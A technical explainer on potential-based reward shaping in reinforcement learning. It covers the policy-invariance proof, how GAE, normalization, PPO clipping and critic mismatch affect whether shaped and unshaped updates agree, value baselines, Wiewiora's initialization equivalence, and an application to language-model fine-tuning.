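# Potential-based reward shaping with value baselines, generalized advantage estimation and advantage normalization

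## Potential-based shaping and the steps of a policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent chooses an action, its environment returns an observation, and the aim is to maximize the total reward. Training is slow when rewards are rare. A robot that earns a single point on reaching a door may take thousands of steps before it has anything to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. Mahajan's course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 built up complex behaviour in animals from simple steps.

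Adding rewards can lead an agent to learn something other than the intended task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a case from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it gained reward on part of each lap and lost none on the rest.

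Potential-based shaping prevents this. It assigns every state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the agent's reward at each step. Without discounting, the added reward over a closed loop is zero, because the increases and decreases in potential cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

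The guarantee for potential-based shaping concerns exact returns over whole episodes. Policy-gradient training usually estimates these returns from short stretches of experience, using a learned value function, and rescales the estimates before using them. Each of these operations can leave some of the shaping reward uncancelled.

### The theorem and its proof

A Markov decision process is the usual model of such a task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s' | s, a) of moving from state s to state s' after action a, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a, s') for each transition, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

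The value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when following the policy π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following π from then on. The advantage, Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

Now let Φ be any real-valued function of the state. The shaping term for a step from s to s' is

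F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

and the shaped learner receives r + F wherever the unshaped learner receives r. Over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The sum therefore telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and the starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note that γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes as the episode length n goes to infinity, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. For episodes that end, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removes this term by setting the potential of the terminal state to zero.

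The whole effect of shaping on a complete return is then to subtract the potential of the state where the return begins. Starting the count from an arbitrary state s, and using a prime for the shaped task, this gives

V'π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s)

Q'π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s)

A'π(s, a) = Aπ(s, a)

The potential cancels out of the advantage because the action value and the state value both contain it. These identities hold for every policy, including one that observes only part of the state, because the shaping terms telescope along any trajectory. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) use this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* to extend the guarantee to an agent that sees only part of a grid, up to a small term for episodes that reach the time limit.

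Ng and colleagues proved that, for processes with finitely many states and actions, the shaped and original processes have the same optimal policies under any potential Φ. This holds without further conditions when γ is below 1. When γ = 1, Klassen states that there must be an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and which yields no more reward. Every policy must reach that state with probability 1, and its potential must be zero.

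The 1999 proof starts from the Bellman equation, in which the optimal action value Q⋆(s, a) equals the expected value of the reward plus γ times the highest Q⋆ in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped process, with Q⋆ − Φ as its solution. Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the ranking of actions in s does not change. Any policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount in both processes, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

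Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the transitions. Jenner and colleagues later showed that this converse holds under a weaker assumption than the original proof made. It is enough that, wherever two different next states are possible, distinct actions can lead to them. A designer who wants a guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies in an unfamiliar environment therefore has little choice but to use a potential. The proof that potentials give this guarantee is usually dated later, but *Reward Shaping* credits Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

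### A two-action example

A two-step task shows where the cancellation can fail. From state s, action L leads to state l and action R leads to state r, both with no reward. The next step ends the task, with reward 1 from l and 0.8 from r. Rewards are undiscounted (γ = 1), and the policy picks L and R with equal probability. The potentials are Φ(s) = 0.5, Φ(l) = 0, Φ(r) = 1 and zero at the terminal state. L is the better action by 0.2, but the potential is higher at r than at l, as a distance-to-goal potential might be at a dead end.

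| Action in s | Original rewards | Shaping terms | Shaped rewards | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0, then 1 | −0.5, then 0 | −0.5, then 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R | 0, then 0.8 | +0.5, then −1 | 0.5, then −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both returns fall by Φ(s) = 0.5, so the return for L is still 0.2 higher than the return for R. The value of s also falls by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4, so the advantages in s stay at +0.1 for L and −0.1 for R. The value of r falls from 0.8 to −0.2.

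On the first step alone, the shaped reward is 1.0 higher for R, a gap five times the true one and in the wrong direction. The −1 on leaving r corrects this one step later. An estimator makes only part of that correction if it gives the second step less weight than the first, or if it replaces the second step with an estimate that ignores the potential.

### One PPO update, in order

A policy-gradient method stores the policy in a neural network with parameters θ and adjusts θ so that better-than-average actions become more likely. The usual estimator of the gradient is

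ĝ = average over t of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ and Âₜ is an estimate of the advantage of action aₜ. Shaping can affect this expression only through Âₜ, because the probabilities π(aₜ | sₜ) do not contain the reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely known algorithm of this type. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and Atari games, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it as the starting point for training language models. PPO alternates between collecting data and taking gradient steps over several passes through that data.

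The data come from a rollout, in which several copies of the environment run under the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often far fewer than in a full episode. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) gives defaults of 128 steps for Atari and 2,048 for robotics in OpenAI's original code, while a single Atari episode can last 100,000 steps. If a rollout stops mid-episode, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains uncancelled at the end of the shaping sum.

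Rewards may also change before they reach the learner. In the robotics version of the code, a wrapper divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10. Shaping changes that running sum and therefore the divisor. The divisor also drifts during training, so two shaping terms that should cancel can be scaled differently, and clipping one of them also stops them from cancelling.

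Once the rollout is complete, a network called the critic estimates the value of each state in it. The estimate for the last state replaces all the rewards that would have followed, which is called bootstrapping. Write V for the critic of the unshaped learner and U for the critic of the shaped one. Since the true values differ by the potential Φ, U should equal V − Φ, but a newly initialised network contains no information about Φ. (For learners that store action values, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the potential to the initial values has the same effect as shaping.) In some tasks the critic may never learn the shift exactly. For example, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's critic received only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 view of the grid, while the potential depended on the agent's position on the full map.

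From the rewards and the critic's scores PPO forms a temporal-difference error, or TD error, for each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The shaped learner computes

δ'ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + γU(sₜ₊₁) − U(sₜ)

A single TD error holds a single shaping term. It has no neighbours to telescope with, so any cancellation has to come from U.

One TD error is already a rough estimate of the advantage. It has low variance, but it inherits the critic's mistakes. Adding k of them with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on gives an estimate that uses k actual rewards before it falls back on the critic, which lowers the bias and raises the variance. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed, averages these estimates over all k with weights (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ lies between 0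 and 1. The average collapses to

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first TD error remains. With λ = 1, the estimate is the full return minus V(sₜ), and the critic is only a baseline. A baseline depends on the state but not on the action, and it reduces variance without changing the expected gradient. PPO truncates the sum at the end of the rollout.

Shaping terms telescope only if each has exactly γ times the weight of the one before, but GAE makes that factor γλ. The potential of sₜ₊₁ then enters Âₜ with weight γ from one shaping term and −γλ from the next, leaving γ(1 − λ)Φ(sₜ₊₁) unless the critic offsets it. Schulman et al. (2015) observe that a TD error is itself a shaped reward, with the critic as the potential. GAE is the sum of these shaped rewards, discounted by γλ instead of γ.

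PPO next shuffles the rollout and splits it into minibatches. Within each minibatch, it normalizes the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If the shaped and unshaped estimates are equal on every sample, the normalized ones are equal too. If they differ on a few samples, the mean and standard deviation generally differ as well, which makes the normalized advantages differ on the rest of the minibatch.

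The gradient steps come last. Let ρₜ be the probability of action aₜ under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ )

where clip holds ρₜ within the stated bounds and ε is typically 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases in probability once ρₜ passes 1.2. For one with a negative advantage, it stops rewarding decreases below 0.8. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues reports an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the update.

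If the shaped and unshaped advantages agree, clipping adds no discrepancy. If they differ, the sign of Âₜ matters a good deal, because it determines whether the update raises or lowers the action's probability and which of the two clipping bounds applies. The critic can also affect the policy update. It trains during the same passes, towards the target Âₜ + V(sₜ), and the original code caps the combined norm of the policy and critic gradients at 0.5. Large errors in a shaped critic can therefore shrink the policy's step even when the advantages match.

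### Three senses of a match

"Shaping changes nothing" can mean three things, which differ in strength.

The weakest requirement is that any policy optimal in the shaped task is also optimal in the original. Doubling every reward also meets this requirement, even though it doubles the policy gradient.

A stronger sense of equivalence is that the expected gradient stays the same, meaning that the estimator ĝ, averaged over all the rollouts the current policy could produce, gives the same vector with and without shaping. Estimates from individual rollouts may still differ, and so may the amount of noise. The noise also affects the update over PPO's several passes, because clipping depends on the sign of each advantage estimate and not on their average.

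In the strongest sense of equivalence, two learners make the same update. Every sample has the same advantage estimate in both learners, so if nothing else in the update differs, two runs with the same random seed end the step with identical policies.

The 1999 theorem shows only that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The 2015 GAE paper also credits Ng and colleagues with showing that the policy gradient is unchanged. This is true for exact returns, because any policy's expected shaped return is its expected original return minus the average of Φ(s₀), which does not depend on θ. In the two-action example, if θ is the log-odds of choosing L, the gradient is ½ · ½ · 0.2 = 0.05 in both tasks. But this is the gradient of the true expected return. PPO follows an estimate of it built from an imperfect critic, a choice of λ and a rollout of limited length, and the expected value of that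 estimate need not be 0.05 in either task.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that potential-based shaping leaves advantages and gradients unaffected in theory, but that training may behave differently because of function approximation and exploration heuristics. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial action values and the size of the external rewards, although the theorem depends on neither.

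*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests shaping in a market-making game whose solution is known. It uses the exact optimal value function as the potential and compares PPO trained with and without shaping, from the same initial weights and on the same market paths. Shaping shifted every episode's return by the same constant, so it could not change the ranking of policies, but it raised the standard deviation of the per-step reward by about 75%.

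## Full returns without bootstrapping: the potential acts as a baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. It runs each episode to its end, adds up the discounted rewards that followed every action, and uses that sum as the advantage estimate Âₜ. It has no critic, so it cannot bootstrap. Write Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … for the return from step t. With zero potential at the terminal state, the telescoping sum changes this to

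G'ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

Both learners multiply the same vector, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), by numbers that differ by Φ(sₜ). This difference depends on the state but not the action, so the potential acts as a baseline.

### The baseline identity

In a given state s, shaping adds −Φ(s) ∇ log π(a | s) to the update. Its average over the policy's actions is zero, because

Σₐ π(a | s) Φ(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Φ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0

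The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and the last uses the fact that the action probabilities sum to 1. The result holds in every state, so it also holds on average over the states the policy visits. The shaped and unshaped learners therefore have the same expected gradient under any potential, whether or not it is useful.

Schulman and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the subtracted amount may depend on anything that happened before aₜ, but not on aₜ itself. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) studies potentials φ(s, a) that score actions as well as states. With the shaping term γφ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ, aₜ), the return falls by φ(sₜ, aₜ), which biases the gradient. Adding φ(sₜ, aₜ) back to the return removes the bias, but it also removes the shaping. A backward-looking term, φ(sₜ, aₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ,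 avoids the bias without this correction. If φ is zero at the end, the term's discounted sum from step t depends only on the previous state and action, which are already fixed when the agent chooses aₜ.

In the two-action example, individual updates can differ while their average stays the same. θ is again the log-odds of L, and the update multiplies the return by +0.5 when L is sampled and by −0.5 when R is sampled.

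| Φ(s) | Return after L | Return after R | Update if L | Update if R | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 1 | 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.2025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.25 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2025 |
| 5 | −4 | −4.2 | −2 | +2.1 | 0.05 | 4.2025 |

Only the potential of s appears in the table. The misleading potential at r has no effect on a full return.

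### When the potential reduces variance

Write u for ∇ log π(a | s). With a baseline b, the variance of the update in state s is the average of (G − b)²‖u‖², minus a term that does not depend on b. This is a quadratic in b with its minimum at

b⋆ = E[G‖u‖²] / E[‖u‖²]

a formula that Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, take from earlier work. Substituting Φ(s) for b shows that shaping changes the variance by

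E[‖u‖²] · Φ(s) · (Φ(s) − 2b⋆)

For a positive b⋆, shaping therefore reduces the noise if Φ(s) lies between 0 and 2b⋆, and increases it otherwise. In the table b⋆ is 0.9, so a potential of 1.8 gives the same variance as no shaping. (The calculation treats one state at a time and leaves out correlations between the steps of an episode.)

The squared norm ‖u‖² takes a lot of computation for a large network. According to *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), the standard simplification is to ignore it, which makes the value function the best baseline. On this reasoning, a good potential is close to Vπ. If Φ equals Vπ exactly, the shaped return from every state averages zero.

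The simplification can fail badly. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, give a counterexample with a two-armed bandit, where the agent makes one choice per episode. The arms give rewards of 1 and 0, and p is the probability of choosing the better one. The variance is p(1 − p)³ without a baseline and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with the exact value function as baseline. The second is larger once p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.9, the value baseline raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.0576, a factor of 64, because b⋆ is only 0.1 while the value is 0.9. So even a perfect potential can add noise late in training, when the policy has nearly settled.

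A badly scaled potential is a more ordinary problem. The invariance theorem holds for a potential Φ of any size, even one 100 times larger than any return, and it still holds if a constant is added. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that raising the potential by c in every non-terminal state lowers the shaping sum of a complete episode by c. For REINFORCE, this raises the baseline by c everywhere. Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), use such a shift to make shaping more effective without adjusting a learner's initial action values.

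Klissarov and Precup (2020) made an earlier attempt to compare potentials with value baselines in *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained a network to spread information about rewards between neighbouring states and used its output, a probability, as Φ. Their learner weighted the original action values by α and the shaped ones by 1 − α, so the effective baseline was (1 − α)Φ. They derived an upper bound on the variance and showed that in almost all practical tasks it is lower than the corresponding bound for the value function, because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a value can reach the largest reward divided by 1 − γ.

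The result compares worst cases, so it does not show that the actual variance is lower. A baseline close to zero has a low worst-case bound because it subtracts very little from the return. When the lowest possible reward is zero or negative, Klissarov and Precup's bound is smallest at α = 1, where there is no shaping.

### Adding a learned baseline

Many implementations also subtract a learned baseline U(sₜ), so the shaped learner uses Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) − U(sₜ). Once U equals V − Φ, the potential cancels and leaves Gₜ − V(sₜ), which is what the unshaped learner uses with baseline V. The two learners then make the same update on every sample, so Φ no longer affects the variance.

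Until then, the critics differ by a mismatch e(s) = U(s) − (V(s) − Φ(s)), and the shaped estimate is lower than the unshaped one by e(sₜ). In the two-action example, if both critics start at zero, the mismatch in s is 0.5, and the two learners make the different updates in the first two rows of the table. But e depends only on the state, so the baseline identity still applies and the expected gradients match at every stage of the critic's training. This is GAE with λ = 1, which Schulman and colleagues show is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is. This guarantee does not extend to λ below 1.

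The identity also requires that the critic has not yet been trained on the current batch's returns. Gₜ depends on aₜ, so a critic fitted to Gₜ contains information about aₜ. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy before the critic. They note that if the critic completely overfit the batch, every TD error and the policy gradient would be zero.

### A fine-tuned language model as a shaped reward

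*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies the baseline identity to language models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give high probability to the tokens (words or parts of words) in example answers. Li and colleagues argue that this also teaches the model an implicit reward for each token, which reinforcement learning can use to improve the model further.

In their setup, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. They treat the model's raw output scores as action values Q(s, a) and define a "soft" state value V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). The model's log-probability for a token is then Q(s, a) − V(s). If the action values also satisfy the soft Bellman equation Q(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁), substitution gives

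log π_SFT(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The reward log π_SFT is a shaped version of r, with γ = 1 and V as the potential. Its sum from step t to the end of the answer equals the return under r minus V(sₜ). REINFORCE therefore has the same expected gradient whether it uses log π_SFT or r.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Rewards are undiscounted.
- Each token determines the next state with certainty.
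- The soft value is zero at the end of the answer.
- The soft Bellman equation holds with a temperature of 1, the setting that controls how sharply probabilities follow the scores.

The discount matters because the potential terms in the formula are not multiplied by γ. If the learner still discounts its returns, the sum also contains (1 − γ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + γV(sₜ₊₂) + …]. This extra term depends on later states, and hence on the action, so it is not a baseline. Li and colleagues tried discounts from 0.93 to 1 on four models and got the best results at 1.

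Adding the same number to all of a model's scores in one state leaves its probabilities unchanged but changes V, and therefore r, so the log-probabilities fit a family of rewards that differ by shaping. The identity guarantees that these rewards all give the same gradient. Whether any of them is the reward people care about depends on how well the example answers reflect that reward.

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that equal expected gradients do not guarantee equal results. They trained one version of each model on r and another on log π_SFT alone, and a judge model compared each version's answers with those of the original fine-tuned model. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, LLaMA-3.1-8B had a win rate of 58.8% when trained on r and 49.8% when trained on log π_SFT. Across the four models, the gap was 8 to 13 points. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of log π_SFT to a bias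 towards short answers, since every extra token adds a negative number, but r has the same bias if the identity holds exactly, because it then ranks answers to the same prompt in the same order. The difference must come from noise, a violated assumption or another part of the training code, which included clipping and a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Li and colleagues' best-performing reward was log π_SFT − log π_ref, where π_ref is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. This reward raised the LLaMA win rate to 60.6%. They call the saved copy a baseline, but log π_ref depends on the chosen token, so subtracting it changes the expected gradient.

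### Why equal expected gradients can lead to different policies

A learner updates its policy using one sampled batch rather than the expected gradient, then collects the next batch with the updated policy. Suppose the first episode in the two-action example samples R. Without shaping, the update is −0.4 and makes the worse action more likely, whereas with Φ(s) = 0.9 it is +0.05 and makes the better action more likely. The shaped and unshaped learners then sample from different policies.

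Taking several gradient steps on the same batch makes shaped and unshaped training differ further. After the first step, the policy's parameters depend on the actions in the batch, so averaging over those actions no longer cancels the baseline exactly. PPO's clipping can prevent cancellation even with unlimited data. Suppose the policy already chooses L 90% of the time and there is no critic. The first gradient step is the same with and without shaping, but later steps differ. Without shaping, both returns are positive, and the clipped objective keeps increasing until L reaches 100%, because L's probability ratio can rise only to 1.11, below the clipping limit of 1.2. With Φ(s) = 1.5, the returns are −0.5 and −0.7. Once the probability of R has fallen from 10% to 8%, clipping stops the objective from rewarding further decreases. Beyond that point, only the negative return for L affects the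 gradient, so the objective peaks with L at 92%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's PPO makes 10 passes over each batch, while Pan and colleagues take a single step per batch and need no clipping.

Baselines also affect how quickly a policy commits to an action. When the baseline is low, most returns exceed it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just tried. When it is high, most returns fall below it, which pushes the agent towards actions it has not tried. To separate this effect from variance, Chung and colleagues compared baselines at equal distances above and below b⋆, which give the same variance. They used a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With the baseline 0.5 below b⋆, the policy quickly became deterministic and sometimes settled on the second-best arm. With the baseline 0.5 above b⋆, all 15 runs reached the best arm, though sometimes more slowly.

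They used the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy and so makes large updates for unlikely actions. They proved that with this method, the policy can converge to a suboptimal one with positive probability under the minimum-variance baseline, but converges to the optimal one with probability 1 under another baseline that has higher variance. This second baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so every update increases the probability of choosing the best arm.

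In one of their examples, a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs converged to the worse arm, depending on the step size. A shaping potential of −1 in the only state and 0 at the end has the same effect as this baseline, since it adds 1 to both rewards. Without the potential, the worse arm gives a reward of 0 and causes no update, so the policy can only improve. Negative potentials are common in practice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's distance potentials, for example, start at −1 and rise to 0 at the goal.

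Chung and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms, where the best of three goals was in the furthest room. With a baseline 1 below b⋆, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned more but did not fully converge to the best policy.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up co-authored by Chung and Thomas, explains that the value baseline helps the natural policy gradient by keeping the policy from committing to one action too quickly. Lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. Without a baseline, repeatedly sampling one action can shrink the probability of all the others exponentially, and the agent may never try them again. With the value baseline, the updates shrink as the policy settles on an action, because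 the value approaches that action's return. The paper proves that the policy then converges to the optimum with probability 1, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Convergence can still be slow. In one simulation that began with an 88% preference for the second-best of 20 actions, the policy took about 8 million updates to move away from that action.

The proof uses the exact value of the current policy, which changes during learning while a fixed potential stays the same. If Φ(s) is below the return of a bad action, that action keeps getting positive updates however often the agent repeats it. Using the optimal value function as the potential avoids this because no policy can exceed it on average, so shaped returns average zero or less. This does not guarantee faster learning. In the market-making experiment in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, shaping with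 this potential raised the mean payoff by 1.57, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of five seeds improved.

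## Setting up the critic so that shaped and unshaped updates coincide

With full returns, a critic that doesn't account for the potential can add noise but not bias. When a learner bootstraps, part of each return estimate comes from the critic, and the shaped and unshaped updates agree on every sample only if their critics differ by the potential. Wiewiora proved the earliest version of this result in 2003 for Q-learning, which bootstraps at every step and derives its policy directly from a table of action values.

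### Wiewiora's equivalence

A Q-learner stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in s, receiving r and arriving in s', it computes an error and moves the entry by a fraction α of that error, where α is the learning rate:

error = r + γ · max over b of Q(s', b) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · error

Wiewiora compares two such learners. One receives shaped rewards and starts from a table Q₀. The other receives the original rewards and starts from Q₀ + Φ, so every entry for state s is higher by Φ(s). He proves that if both process the same experiences with the same learning rate, their tables change by the same amounts throughout.

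The proof is by induction. Let D(s, a) be the total change in the shaped learner's entry since the start, and suppose that the unshaped learner's entry has changed by the same amount. This is true at the start, when D is zero everywhere. On the next experience, the shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ · max over b of [Q₀(s', b) + D(s', b)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

and the unshaped learner's error is

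r + γ · max over b of [Q₀(s', b) + Φ(s') + D(s', b)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) + D(s, a)]

Φ(s') is the same for every action b, so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s'). The two errors are then equal term by term. Both entries move by the same amount, and the supposition still holds for the next experience. (If s' is terminal, the unshaped error has no future term that could contain Φ(s'), so the errors agree only if Φ(s') is zero.)

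The theorem assumes that both learners have the same experiences, but a learner's experiences depend on the actions it chooses. Wiewiora therefore requires that the policy's action probabilities depend only on the differences between the action values in a state. The two tables differ by Φ(s) for every action in s, so the differences between actions are the same in both tables, and both learners choose each action with the same probability. With the same random seed, they choose the same action, so their experiences stay the same.

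Most of the common policies meet this condition. In the two-action example, the true action values in s are 1 and 0.8 without shaping, and 0.5 and 0.3 with it. A softmax policy, which weights each action by the exponential of its value, picks L 55% of the time in both cases. A policy that weighted each action by its value would pick L 55.6% of the time without shaping and 62.5% with it.

Wiewiora concludes that in a task with discrete states, a designer could put the potential into the initial table of values and leave the rewards unchanged. A potential can therefore do as much harm as a bad initial table. He cites earlier work showing that when initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time.

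Müller and Kudenko show how sensitive learning can be to a table's initial values. They used the optimal value function as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, which makes the shaped value of every optimal action zero. A table that started at zero converged quickly, but tables that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. By Wiewiora's theorem, all three behave like unshaped learners whose initial values are the optimal state values plus 0, 1 or −1, respectively.

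*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) likewise attributes the practical gains from shaping to optimistic or pessimistic initial values. It studies ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise picks one at random. In the tabular case, the paper's measure of exploration efficiency depends on the reward only through the returns of policies, so potential-based shaping does not change it.

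### The same identity for PPO

Wiewiora notes that the result extends to other temporal-difference methods. In an actor-critic method such as PPO, the critic takes the place of the table. Suppose the shaped learner's critic is U = V − Φ. Its TD error is then

δ'ₜ = rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + γ[V(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] − [V(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ)] = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = δₜ

The potentials cancel within each step's TD error. GAE is a weighted sum of TD errors, so for every λ it gives the same advantages with and without shaping. PPO's clipped objective depends on the reward only through those advantages, so it is also unchanged. The critic's target, Âₜ + U(sₜ), is lower than the unshaped target by Φ(sₜ), but so is the critic's prediction, so the squared error stays the same. The condition on the policy is no longer needed, because the actor is a separate network and the critic affects it only through the advantages.

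The match does not depend on how accurate V is. The table below gives the TD errors for untrained critics in the two-action example.

| Learner and critic | L, first step | L, second step | R, first step | R, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped, V = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shaped, U = −Φ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shaped, U = 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar state the identity for TD errors and GAE. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTMINER*, prove it for PPO's losses too, in an appendix to their method for recovering the text prompt behind a generated image. Between them, the two papers name these conditions:

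- The shaping term uses the same discount as the learner. With a different discount γ₂ in the shaping term, (γ₂ − γ)Φ(sₜ₊₁) remains in every TD error.
- The potential is zero at terminal states.
- At a time limit, the learner bootstraps from the last state instead of treating it as terminal.
- The learner receives the rewards without normalization.
- The shift by Φ applies to both the critic's predictions and its targets.

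Khabibullaev and Dandekar's own training code normalizes rewards, so they describe the identity as approximate in their experiments.

### How the mismatch fades

People often add shaping to the rewards and leave the critic unchanged. If the shaped critic U and the unshaped critic V start with the same values, the mismatch e = U − (V − Φ) is initially Φ.

Rearranging the definition gives U + Φ = V + e, so the shaped learner computes the same TD errors as an unshaped learner with critic V + e. At the start of training, that critic is V + Φ, which is again Wiewiora's initialization.

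Training then removes the mismatch, at a rate that is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose the policy is fixed, both critics are tables, and both learn from the same data using TD(0), which moves each value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the policy, and R the vector of expected rewards. One update of all states is

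V ← V + α(R + γPV − V)

U ← U + α(R + γPΦ − Φ + γPU − U)

Adding Φ to both sides of the second line gives

U + Φ ← (U + Φ) + α(R + γP(U + Φ) − (U + Φ))

This is the first line with U + Φ in place of V. Subtracting the first line removes the rewards and leaves

e ← (I − α(I − γP)) e

where I is the identity matrix. For a single observed transition from s to s', this becomes e(s) ← (1 − α)e(s) + αγe(s'), so each visit to s pulls its mismatch towards γ times the mismatch in the next state.

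When α is at most 1, each update multiplies the largest absolute value of e by at most 1 − α(1 − γ), because γPe is an average of mismatches multiplied by γ. A constant mismatch in a task that never ends shrinks by exactly this factor, since its average is the same constant. At the other extreme, a mismatch that flips sign at every step is multiplied by 1 − α(1 + γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the constant mismatch takes about 693 updates to halve and the alternating one takes about 3.

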